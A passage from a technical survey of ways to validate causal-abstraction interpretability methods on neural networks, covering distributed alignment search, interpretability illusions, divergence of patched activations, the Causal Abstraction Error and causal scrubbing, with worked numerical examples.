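| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has about three times the raw effect of the probe at every model size in the table, but the probe scores higher on selectivity in the three larger models. Much of DAS's advantage comes from its ability to make the model produce whatever answer the training examples require. Arora and colleagues attribute this ability to DAS's access to the model's outputs during training.

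The new words in this control still follow the original division between "he" sentences and "she" sentences, which the model may well represent. A strong effect on "dog" and "give" therefore shows only that DAS can attach a real distinction to an arbitrary answer, not that it can create a distinction the model lacks.

To test whether the search invented the match, an experimenter can shuffle the variable's values. In the adder, each pair of digits (X, Y) would get the value of S from another pair and keep it in both training and testing. For example, if (7, 1) gets 15, swapping S from the source (7, 1, 5) into the base (2, 3, 4) should give 15 + 4 = 19. Adding the digits does not require the network to store this value. If the search scores nearly as well on the shuffled values as on the real sums, it can probably memorise whatever variable it is given.

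The shuffled variable should be tested on new combinations of base and source, but with digit pairs that appeared in training, because the shuffled value of an unseen pair is unpredictable. A poor score then rules out simple memorisation. It does not rule out a map that computes the real sum itself, since the real sum is easier to learn than an arbitrary table. The random network is a better check for such a map.

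### Testing on new kinds of input

The Pythia experiment with new names shows why the test inputs should differ in kind from the training inputs, in a way that would not matter if the summary were true. For indirect object identification, the test inputs could use different names, a different verb or a longer sentence. Alpaca's left-boundary subspace passed such a test when it worked on a new price range.

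The experimenter also has to check the network's ordinary accuracy on the new inputs. If accuracy stays high but IIA falls sharply, the map probably depended on details of the training inputs, or the network handles the new inputs differently. Either way, the experimenter should be less confident that the summary holds generally. If accuracy falls too, the network may be unable to do the new version of the task, so the result provides little evidence about the map.

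The test can also run in the other direction, using the variable to predict where the network will succeed. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others that did this with linear maps. In the price task, new inputs might give prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, models answered correctly when they had fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used. A map that had only memorised its training pairs probably wouldn't support such predictions.

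### Calibrating on a network with a known structure

The controls so far detect searches that succeed too easily. Researchers also need to know whether a search can find a variable that is really there, which requires a network whose structure they already know. Interchange intervention training, from the 2022 paper that defined IIA, is one way to build such a network.

Unlike DAS, interchange intervention training fixes the location of each variable and trains the network. For the adder, an experimenter could assign S to the first eight neurons of a layer. At each training step, they swap those neurons' values between two inputs and adjust the network's weights to move the output towards the summary's prediction. They also train the network on ordinary sums. If every swap produces the predicted output after training, the summary is true of those neurons because the training made it true,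 at least for the inputs tested.

The experimenter then runs the search without specifying where S is. A low score would mean that the search can miss a variable that exists, so its failures on other networks would be weak evidence that a variable is absent. The experimenter should also search the same eight neurons for a variable they do not carry, such as Y + Z. A high score would be more serious, because it would show that the search can confirm a false summary even in a trained network that does the task well.

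Training determines what happens when someone swaps the chosen neurons, but the network can still keep other copies or combinations of its inputs elsewhere, possibly including the false variable, Y + Z. The search for that variable must therefore stay within neurons whose contents the experimenter has checked. One check is to swap all eight neurons between inputs with the same X + Y and confirm that the output does not change.

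A network built this way is also likely to be tidier than a language model, because training puts its variable in one place, while a language model may spread the same quantity over many components. If a search fails on this network, there is little reason to trust it on the language model. Success is weaker evidence that the search will work on the language model, especially if the variable there would have to stand for many partial rules.

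## Checking whether the patched states are ones the network uses

A search over rotations can produce a false match, even though a rotation cannot compute a variable the way a flexible non-linear map can. A swap may create an internal state that no real input produces, and the output may change only because of that state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen with a single direction in activation space.

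### Two directions that do nothing on their own

Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, u and w. The activation along u is 1 if the input has some property and −1 if it does not. Of the two directions, later layers use only w, and the activation along w is 0 on every real input. The layer therefore plays no part in how the network uses the property.

Write each state as (u, w), so that the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). An experimenter now swaps along the direction halfway between the two, v = (u + w)/√2:

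1. The base has the value −1/√2 along v and the source has 1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. The swap adds √2 times v to the base, which is (1, 1).
3. The patched state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The activation along w is now 1, a value it never has on real inputs, and the output moves. If the base and source trade places, the patched state is (0, −1) and the output moves the other way. The direction v therefore behaves as if it carried the property, although other swaps in the same layer do nothing:

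| What the experimenter swaps | Patched state | Value along w |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | 0 |
| w | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| v | (0, 1) | 1 |

The value along v and the rest of the state each come from a real run, as an interchange intervention requires, but their combination is new. Gradient descent can find v easily because patching along a direction at an angle α to u sets w to sin 2α, which grows steadily until α reaches 45°, where u and w are mixed equally. Testing on held-out inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because u varies with the property on those inputs too.

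### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model should complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names to the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to pick a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seems to contribute very little.

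The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They replaced the value along each direction with the value from a sentence with the opposite name order, so a successful swap should make the model output the wrong name.

They then split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part it does not. The MLP's 3,072 hidden activations affect the rest of the network only through a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are unread. They found no completely unread direction in the residual stream, so there they counted as read only the part that three of the name-picking heads use.

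The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, each swap removed. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name. The figures in brackets show how often the model answered with the wrong name.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 124% (54.8%) |
| The learned direction | 47% (4.2%) | 141% (74.8%) |
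| Its read part | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63.1%) |
| Its unread part | 0% (0.0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

The MLP column resembles the two-dimensional example. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside the layer removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the unread part of the direction was removed, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its unread part.

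Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, places, objects and sentence patterns. A larger subspace made little difference. With 100 dimensions, the MLP swap removed 62% of the preference and flipped 13% of the answers.

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the MLP result could come from two real signals that normally cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along (u − w)/√2 gives (0, −1), which exactly offsets the effect of v. They built an MLP with random weights, trained DAS on its activations, and added the effect of each swap to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the original one, although it could not reflect anything GPT-2 had learned to do in that layer.

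They expect directions like this in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations vary with the signal it receives, and its output matrix can push the residual stream in the direction that later heads read.

They also found the pattern in GPT2-XL, where swaps along single directions changed the facts the model gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction. They link this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, and suggest that such edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact.

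### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information, and they argue that the test for an illusion also rules out good explanations.

Their counterexample is a small network from the original paper. It copies its input x to the output by way of three hidden neurons, which hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, two different swaps succeed:

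| Direction swapped | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and most of the third neuron's direction lies outside it. The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron's direction, which Makelov and colleagues call faithful, fails the test, as does the mix they call illusory.

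The 1.8 depends on leaving the read part at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. Rescaling removes the failure, although they expect it to make the failure worse. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The illusory mix has the same read direction, so it passes too. Without rescaling, both fail, and the illusory mix keeps more of its effect (40%) than the third neuron does (20%). The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion but not their arithmetic.

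They also point out, more generally, that real inputs can vary along unread directions, so a faithful direction may have a large unread part. In the copying network, it is unclear which direction is the real one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if one rotates the hidden coordinates, the mix takes over the role of the third neuron. They argue that such a rotation is less reasonable in a language model because it would blend an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream, and the components of a transformer seem to have different functions.

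In the second half of their reply, which concerns the experiments, Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% in the MLP as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 is about 92% accurate on the name task. They also criticise the log-odds measure, because a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing any answer.

This criticism applies less to GPT-2, which typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 47% of the log-odds leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change. A low IIA can also be misleading when several components share a signal. When Wu and colleagues tested the attention heads in layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, although the attention output as a whole scored about 48%. The standard they apply to the MLP would imply that none of these heads carries any structure either.

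Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, and it does not apply to the name experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The only summary this can support is a trivial model that returns the source's answer, and the direction probably would not work for any other fact.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same scores, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. They do not explain away the random-weights result, so a learned direction can still change the output substantially at a place where the network does not compute or store the variable. But they do show that a large unread part is not enough to prove that this has happened.

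### When a part does more than the whole

Swapping the entire state at the same place gives a simpler warning sign because it requires no training. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare every learned swap with this full swap. They prove that if a state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole, to a first approximation. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must push the output in the opposite direction.

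In the two-dimensional example, v moves w by 1 and the direction perpendicular to it moves w by −1, so swapping the whole state has no effect. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping the learned direction removed 47% of the preference and swapping the whole layer removed −8%, so the rest of the layer should account for roughly −55%. Swapping the learned direction also had a larger effect than the whole swap in the residual stream (141% against 124%), although both sides agree that the direction there does carry name order.

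Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a swap makes the predicted answer more probable, even beyond the probability the source input would give it. In a film-review task, for example, they trained a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Swapping it moved the log-odds three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and they found this across 14 models.

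IIA counts only top answers, so it often does not reveal the excess, and log-odds are worth reporting too. The excess effect is not evidence for the summary, but it does not show that the summary is false.

### How far patched states are from natural ones

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* begins with a geometric argument that swaps can produce unnatural states. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the coordinates avoids this problem.

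The researchers then tested three common interventions in language models: Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and adding the average difference between two groups of activations. For each, they collected natural states with the values that the intervention was meant to produce. They calculated the Earth Mover's Distance between the patched and natural states, which is roughly the smallest average distance the patched states would have to move to match the natural distribution. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural states and other natural states.

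Some divergence is unavoidable because an intervention has to separate a variable from its usual causes. The paper treats divergence as harmless to many claims if the later layers respond as they would have without it. This happens when the next weights cancel it, or when later layers use only the sign of a value and the swap changes only its size.

Divergence can be harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one worked example, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active, and the third unit is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to either of two class-B states makes the network output class A. For one state, this activates a unit that natural class-A inputs also activate, while for the other it activates only the third unit. The output is the same,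 but only the first result is evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

Whether the divergence matters also depends on the claim. A deviation that the next layer cancels doesn't affect a claim about that layer's output, but it may undermine a claim about what individual weights contribute. Some effects also appear only in certain contexts. In an extension of the same example, the network assigns the patched state to the expected class until a context value exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class.

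The proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. On the Alpaca task, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. When the researchers trained with the new term alone on an artificial task with ten classes, the distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs on artificial tasks, less divergence was also associated with better performance on classes that the search had not seen.

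This remedy reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and the researchers say it is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. They also leave open how to tell the two kinds of divergence apart in general.

### Planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether patched states are ones the network uses by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt and respond only when an intervention pushes a later layer into an unusual state. The researchers then switched the pathways off to check which successful swaps had depended on them.

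Distance from natural states was a poor way to identify swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task that requires "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. They were below chance because the planted-pathway swaps tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful swaps were. On the second task, subject-verb agreement, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62.

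Liu and Chen had more success looking further downstream. Their test reruns a swap while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, the test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some of these cases, but none was reliable.

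DAS also used the planted pathways when they were available. On the pronoun task, planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of successful DAS swaps. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because all information at a token position passes through it, but these searches were in the residual stream and still found the planted pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successful swaps that relied mainly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

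These results show how DAS behaves when a strong hidden pathway exists, but they don't show how common such pathways are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject-verb agreement at the final token, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. The true shares could be higher because the test misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

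### Checks to run

An experimenter can measure how far each patched state is from natural states with the intended values, then do the same for natural states held out from the comparison set to learn what distance is normal. A fixed threshold can be badly wrong. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, and by default flags activations with a distance above 2. Under its formula, natural activations with 4,096 dimensions typically have a distance of about 64, the square root of the number of dimensions. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison in later layers and rerun the swap with neurons in those layers held to their natural ranges, because distance at the patched layer is weak evidence of which pathway produced the answer.

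The experimenter can **split the direction into read and unread parts**. This is easiest in an MLP's hidden layer, where the output matrix determines what the rest of the network can read. The experimenter rescales the read part to length 1 and swaps along it alone, then swaps the whole layer. If neither swap has much effect but swapping along the full direction does, the direction is poor evidence that the layer carries the variable. If the whole-layer swap works, as in the copying network, the split may be inconclusive. In the residual stream, the experimenter first needs to know which later components use the variable.

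**One check is to repeat the search at neighbouring layers and components.** Wu and colleagues did this for name order in GPT-2. The IIA was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. It was 0% in the MLP's output at every layer. These scores suggest that the attention heads add most of the signal and that the MLP does not help produce it.

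## Testing the parts the summary leaves out

Even if every patched state is natural, IIA checks only the network's final output, and only after swaps in the parts aligned with a variable. It can therefore miss cases where the summary gives an intermediate variable the wrong values or leaves out a component that matters.

For an example of the first, suppose a network computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. In a false summary, M is 3x and the output is ⅔M + 3. The network and the summary both return 2x + 3. If an experimenter replaces m with its value from a source input where x = 5, the network returns 10 + 3 = 13. In the summary, M becomes 15, so the predicted output is ⅔ × 15 + 3 = 13. Every swap succeeds because IIA compares only the outputs, not the values of m and M.

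How serious the disagreement is depends on the reading rule. If the author reads M as 1.5 times m, the summary is exact and the disagreement was only about units, but the summary is false if the author claims M is the activation itself.

The test misses the second kind of error because all unmapped components keep their base values during a swap. It never shows what would happen if those components changed.

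### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a measure that covers both kinds of error, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It starts from the error for a single intervention. In the notation of the earlier sections, and for a summary without random variables, this is:

$$e(i, u) = D\Big(H_{\omega(i)}(Y),\ \tau_Y\big(L_i(u)\big)\Big)$$

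- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the summary.
- $u$ stands for background conditions, such as random noise in the network.
- $Y$ is the set of summary variables to compare, which may include intermediate ones.
- $\tau_Y$ reads the values of those variables from the network's state.
- $D$ measures how far apart the two results are.

An exact summary has an error of zero for every intervention. The CAE is the average error over a chosen distribution of interventions and background conditions:

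$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,u}\big[e(i, u)\big]$$

In the earlier variant of the copying network, the output neuron counts $h_2$ twice, but S in the summary corresponds to $h_1 + h_2$. For S = 9 and Z = 3, the summary predicts 12, while the network returns 17 when $(h_1, h_2)$ is (4, 5) and 12 when it is (9, 0). If D is the absolute difference, the two errors are 5 and 0, and their average is 2.5.

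An experimenter can draw the interventions in two ways. In the top-down version, the experimenter picks a value for a summary variable, such as S = 9, and then a random network state that translates into it. In the bottom-up version, the experimenter picks the network state first and translates it into a value of S. If one version gives a CAE of zero, so does the other, but otherwise their scores can differ. With random digits in $h_1$ and $h_2$, S is 0 in 1% of bottom-up runs and 5.3% of top-down runs, which use all 19 values of S equally often. A mistake that occurs only at S = 0 would therefore show up about five times as often in top-down runs.

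Either version can fix several variables in one run. Unlike IIA, both need an explicit reading rule, and the top-down version's rule must also work in reverse.

The experimenter tests the unmapped components by overwriting them with random values in some runs. Méloux and colleagues, who call this a faithfulness test, use Gaussian noise for continuous variables, shifts of −1, 0 or 1 for whole numbers, and random values for true-or-false variables. The summary has no variable for these components, so its prediction stays the same, and any change in the network's output can add to the error.

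This test makes sense only if the summary covers everything the task needs. When an experimenter tests S alone in the adder, no intermediate variable covers the neurons that carry Z to the output. Noise in those neurons would ruin the output even if the account of S were right, so the experimenter must first add a variable for Z. Most of the DAS experiments described earlier align one or two variables in one place and leave the rest of the network unmapped, so their summaries would need similar additions.

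### Six false summaries

Méloux and colleagues built six small test cases, each with a valid and an invalid match between system and summary. A measure detects the invalid match if its scores for the two matches differ significantly over 100 runs. The middle CAE column below shows results without the noise on unmapped components.

| Flaw in the invalid match | IIA | CAE without the noise | Full CAE |
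|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two unmapped switches open a second route to the output (the XOR leak) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The summary has 3x where the system has 2x | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The summary computes y from m, but the system computes it from x | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The summary is wrong only for a value of m that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
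| The summary computes y from x, but the system computes it from m | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Two of the IIA results do not fit the usual definition. In the last case, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the summary is y = 3x + 2. With x = 1 in the base and x = 3 in the source, swapping m gives 11 but the summary predicts 5, so an ordinary swap reveals the error. In the fifth case, m is always 0 or 2 on real inputs, and the summary is wrong only at m = 1, which no ordinary swap can produce. Standard IIA should therefore catch the last case and miss the fifth. The total would still be two out of six, but the published results probably reflect an unusual implementation or an error.

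### The XOR leak

In the second case, the system copies its input x to m and computes:

$$y = m \ \text{OR}\ (a\ \text{XOR}\ b)$$

The summary says that the output simply equals m, and it leaves out a and b, which are both 0 in every ordinary run.

| m | a | b | a XOR b | System's output | Summary's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
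| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An interchange intervention changes m and leaves a and b at 0, so it tests only the first and fifth rows, where the summary is right. The CAE without noise tests the same two rows. Setting a and b to 0 changes nothing because they are already 0, and setting both to 1 also misses the leak. If the experimenter draws all three values at random, the summary is wrong a quarter of the time.

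It is debatable whether this summary should fail. It is right on every real input, and taking a and b from other inputs would never reveal the leak. Like the hidden pathways in the previous section, the leak matters mainly if the summary has to hold on new kinds of input, where a and b might differ.

Noise can also raise a valid summary's error. In the fifth test case, noise on unmapped components sometimes pushed the system into the unusual region that the test was designed to probe, which made the two summaries harder to tell apart.

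### Ten systems with known explanations

The main benchmark compares over thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas of particles described by the ideal gas law, individual predators and prey described by equations for their total numbers, and a 1970s microprocessor described at the level of transistors, logic gates or instructions. Méloux and colleagues made invalid versions of the descriptions by changing a rule, misreading a variable or adding noise. They scaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and required a score of at most 0.10 for a valid description and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

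Measures that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or decodable information did not reliably separate valid summaries from invalid ones. The causal abstraction measures did best and applied to the most systems. The CAE also showed how wrong a summary was. For the ideal gas law, it was about 0.02 in a thin gas and rose to nearly 1 in a dense gas, where the law no longer holds.

When a summary is itself summarised, the total error is also at most the sum of the errors at each step. Suppose a network matches a detailed summary with an error of 0.03, and the detailed summary matches a shorter one with an error of 0.05. The network then matches the shorter one with an error of at most 0.08. The proof requires the interventions at the three levels to be compatible and D to be total variation distance, a standard distance between probability distributions.

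The benchmark supports the general approach better than the test of unmapped components. Most of the ten systems have no unmapped components, so the noise has nothing to act on. One appendix lists the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but according to another, the logic circuit has none. The evidence for adding noise therefore comes mainly from the first two small test cases. The only neural network among the ten is a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a sorting program, so it is much tidier than a trained model.

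Another limit is that Méloux and colleagues built every alignment by hand, using what they knew about each system. The CAE scores a given system, summary and alignment, but it does not prevent someone from searching for an alignment complicated enough to pass, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues identified. If an alignment was found by a search, that search still needs its own controls, even when the CAE is low.

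### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the unmapped components with values from other inputs instead of noise. The idea is to replace every activation that could change without affecting the behaviour if the hypothesis were true, and to do this throughout the network in a single run. The hypothesis here is a summary together with its alignment. The procedure works backwards from the output:

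1. Pick a reference input from the dataset.
2. For each mapped component that feeds the output, pick a random input on which its variable has the same value as on the reference. Take the component's activation from that input.
3. For the unmapped components that feed the output, pick one random input without any restriction and take their activations from it.
4. Apply steps 2 and 3 to whatever feeds each mapped component, and continue back to the network's inputs.
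5. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

Suppose the adder's hypothesis has two variables, S = X + Y and W = Z. With the reference input (2, 3, 4), the experimenter could take S from (1, 4, 8), where S is also 5, and W from (7, 7, 4), where W is also 4. The unmapped components could come from (9, 0, 6). If the hypothesis is true, the network still returns 9.

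Researchers often test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argue that this tests the wrong claim, because a component left out of the summary may still be active, and even necessary in some general way, as long as it carries no information relevant to the task. Replacing its activation with one from another input removes the information but keeps the activation within its usual range. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, favours this replacement for a similar reason and warns that it can give very different results from averaging. Suppose a component is −1 or 1 equally often, and later layers use only its square. Setting the component to its average, 0, changes the square from 1 to 0, but using its value from any other input leaves the square at 1. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*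 (2026) adds that such results also depend on the performance measure and the reference distribution, which researchers often leave implicit.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when its answers are randomly matched to inputs. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Adding an explanation of how two of those heads work gave a score of 88%, and adding an explanation of the third instead gave 84%. Adding both lowered the score to 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements.

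The researchers also studied induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. In a two-layer model, a simple account of the heads responsible recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding more pathways to the account raised this to 86%.

### Where scrubbing and swapping disagree

Causal scrubbing can reject a summary that an interchange test accepts. Suppose an adder stores X + Y in one group of neurons and Z, rounded down to an even number, in another. A third component, a neuron that the summary leaves out, holds 1 if Z is odd and 0 if it is even. The output adds all three. With base (2, 3, 4) and source (7, 1, 5), replacing the base's X + Y with the source's gives 8 + 4 + 0 = 12, as the summary predicts, and every other swap of X + Y also matches the summary. Causal scrubbing replaces the extra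 neuron's value with one from a random input, which makes the output wrong about half the time.

Swapping S and W together from the same source would also reveal the problem. The summary predicts the source's own answer, 13, but the extra neuron still holds the base's 0, so the network returns 12. Swapping every mapped variable together therefore tests the unmapped components without any noise, provided the mapped variables are supposed to determine the output completely.

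The opposite disagreement arises because causal scrubbing allows only replacements that leave the summary's variables unchanged. Suppose an ordinary adder holds X + Y in one group and Z in another. Under a false summary, each group holds all three digits, and the output is the average of the two totals. This summary gives the correct output on every ordinary input. No two inputs have the same three digits, so causal scrubbing can replace nothing and the summary gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention on the first group, with the same base and source as before, refutes the summary, which predicts the average of 13 and 9, or 11, while the network returns 12. A high scrubbing score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless much of the information is irrelevant under that hypothesis.

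Causal scrubbing also compares average performance, so errors can cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that should add up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number is either −1 or 1, and a false hypothesis says that the model ignores it. Replacing the last number with one from another input has these effects:

| Replacement | How often | Error after the replacement |
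|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | 2 |
| −1 in place of 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 in place of −1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score even though half of the model's answers have changed. Comparing the outputs one input at a time would reveal the changes.

Neither method would detect the error in the summary with 3x in place of 2x. Causal scrubbing uses a variable only to group equivalent inputs, and 2x and 3x produce the same groups. Both methods also miss the XOR leak, because their replacements come from real inputs, where a and b are always 0.

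### Small contributions in a large model

A large language model has many components that each matter slightly, so almost any short summary leaves out something that affects the output. Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 33 to 1, which is a log-odds of 3.5, and 1,000 components outside the summary each contribute 0.003 of that. Removing any one of them has no visible effect, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time would call each of them irrelevant. Removing all of them lowers the log-odds to 0.5, which is odds of about 1.6 to 1.

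Replacing many components can also do harm when none of the replacements helps on average. If each replacement independently moves the log-odds up or down by about 0.1, then 1,000 replacements typically move it by about 3.2 in total (0.1 times the square root of 1,000). The combined shift would reverse the model's answer about 13% of the time.

Noise is also hard to use because activations in a language model vary widely in size. Redwood Research points out that noise of a fixed size takes a model away from its usual states and may still have no effect where activations are much larger than the noise. Replacing activations with values from other inputs avoids the problem of size, but replacing many components independently can still create combinations that no real input produces. Causal scrubbing also needs many inputs for each run. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about parentheses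 required up to 51, in a model far smaller than any modern language model.

Some unmapped components lower performance. For example, a model may have components that suppress a heuristic when it does not apply. On inputs where the heuristic does apply, these components only interfere, so replacing their values improves the score. This improvement can hide the drop from replacing other components that help. A score near 100% after replacing all the unmapped components together is therefore stronger evidence if replacing smaller groups of them also has little effect.

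Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, later wrote in a comment on it that the method makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. He said that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that these negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that explanations of modular arithmetic in small networks had held up well. The two comments are compatible, since an explanation of a network trained on one task has much less to leave out.

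For a large model, measuring how much the summary leaves out is therefore more useful than a strict pass or fail. One way is to swap all the mapped variables together and compare the change in log-odds with the change from swapping the whole state at the same place. If the joint swap produces 60% of the full change, the unmapped part of that state accounts for roughly the other 40%. For subspaces found by DAS, the experimenter should first train the swap to match the effect of replacing the whole input, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did. Otherwise, an exaggerated effect from the learned subspace could hide the missing 40%.

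## Reading a score below 100 percent

The best scores for language models so far mostly lie between 60% and 90%. Very different networks can produce the same IIA, even if the no-patch rate and the random-patch score are much lower, so an IIA of 70% does not mean that the summary is 70% true.

### Different networks with similar scores

Suppose the summary of the three-digit adder is right on 80% of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when the base and the source are both among those inputs. The IIA is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is lower than the share of inputs the summary describes correctly.

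In another network, the summary is right on every input, but the network stores S on one scale when X is even and on a different scale when X is odd. Swaps succeed when X is even in both inputs or odd in both, and fail otherwise. The IIA is 50%, ignoring chance matches, although the summary perfectly describes the network on each half of the inputs.

A network could also score 64% because 36% of pairs fail for reasons unrelated to any group of inputs. An IIA of 70% has the same possible explanations. The summary might be right on 84% of inputs and useless on the rest, it might describe two incompatible groups that make up 82% and 18% of the inputs, or 30% of pairs might fail at random.

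Two further measurements separate these cases. The first is a score for each input, counting only the swaps in which it is the base. The second uses three inputs, a, b and c, and measures how often swapping from a into c succeeds when swapping from a into b and from b into c both succeed.

| Network | IIA | Scores of individual inputs | Success from a into c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary right on 80% of inputs | 64% | 80% for most, 0% for a fifth | 100% |
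| Two equal groups, not exchangeable | 50% | 50% for all | 100% |
| Random failures | 64% | About 64% for all | 64% |

Randomly sampled pairs are poorly suited to scoring individual inputs. If an experimenter draws 1,000 pairs from a very large set of inputs, most of the sampled inputs appear only once. Running all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 inputs instead makes each input the base 49 times. An input that the summary does not describe would then score 0%, whereas if failures were random, nearly every input would score between 50% and 78%.

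However, 50 inputs give a poor estimate of the overall score. In the network where the summary is right on 80% of inputs, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 independent pairs. It makes sense to estimate the overall score from random pairs and use a small complete block to study the failures.

Recording what the network outputs when a swap fails also helps explain the failure. If the network usually gives the base's answer, the patch probably had no effect, and the network may store the variable elsewhere for those inputs. An answer that differs from the base's, the source's and the predicted answer suggests that the patch disrupted the computation.

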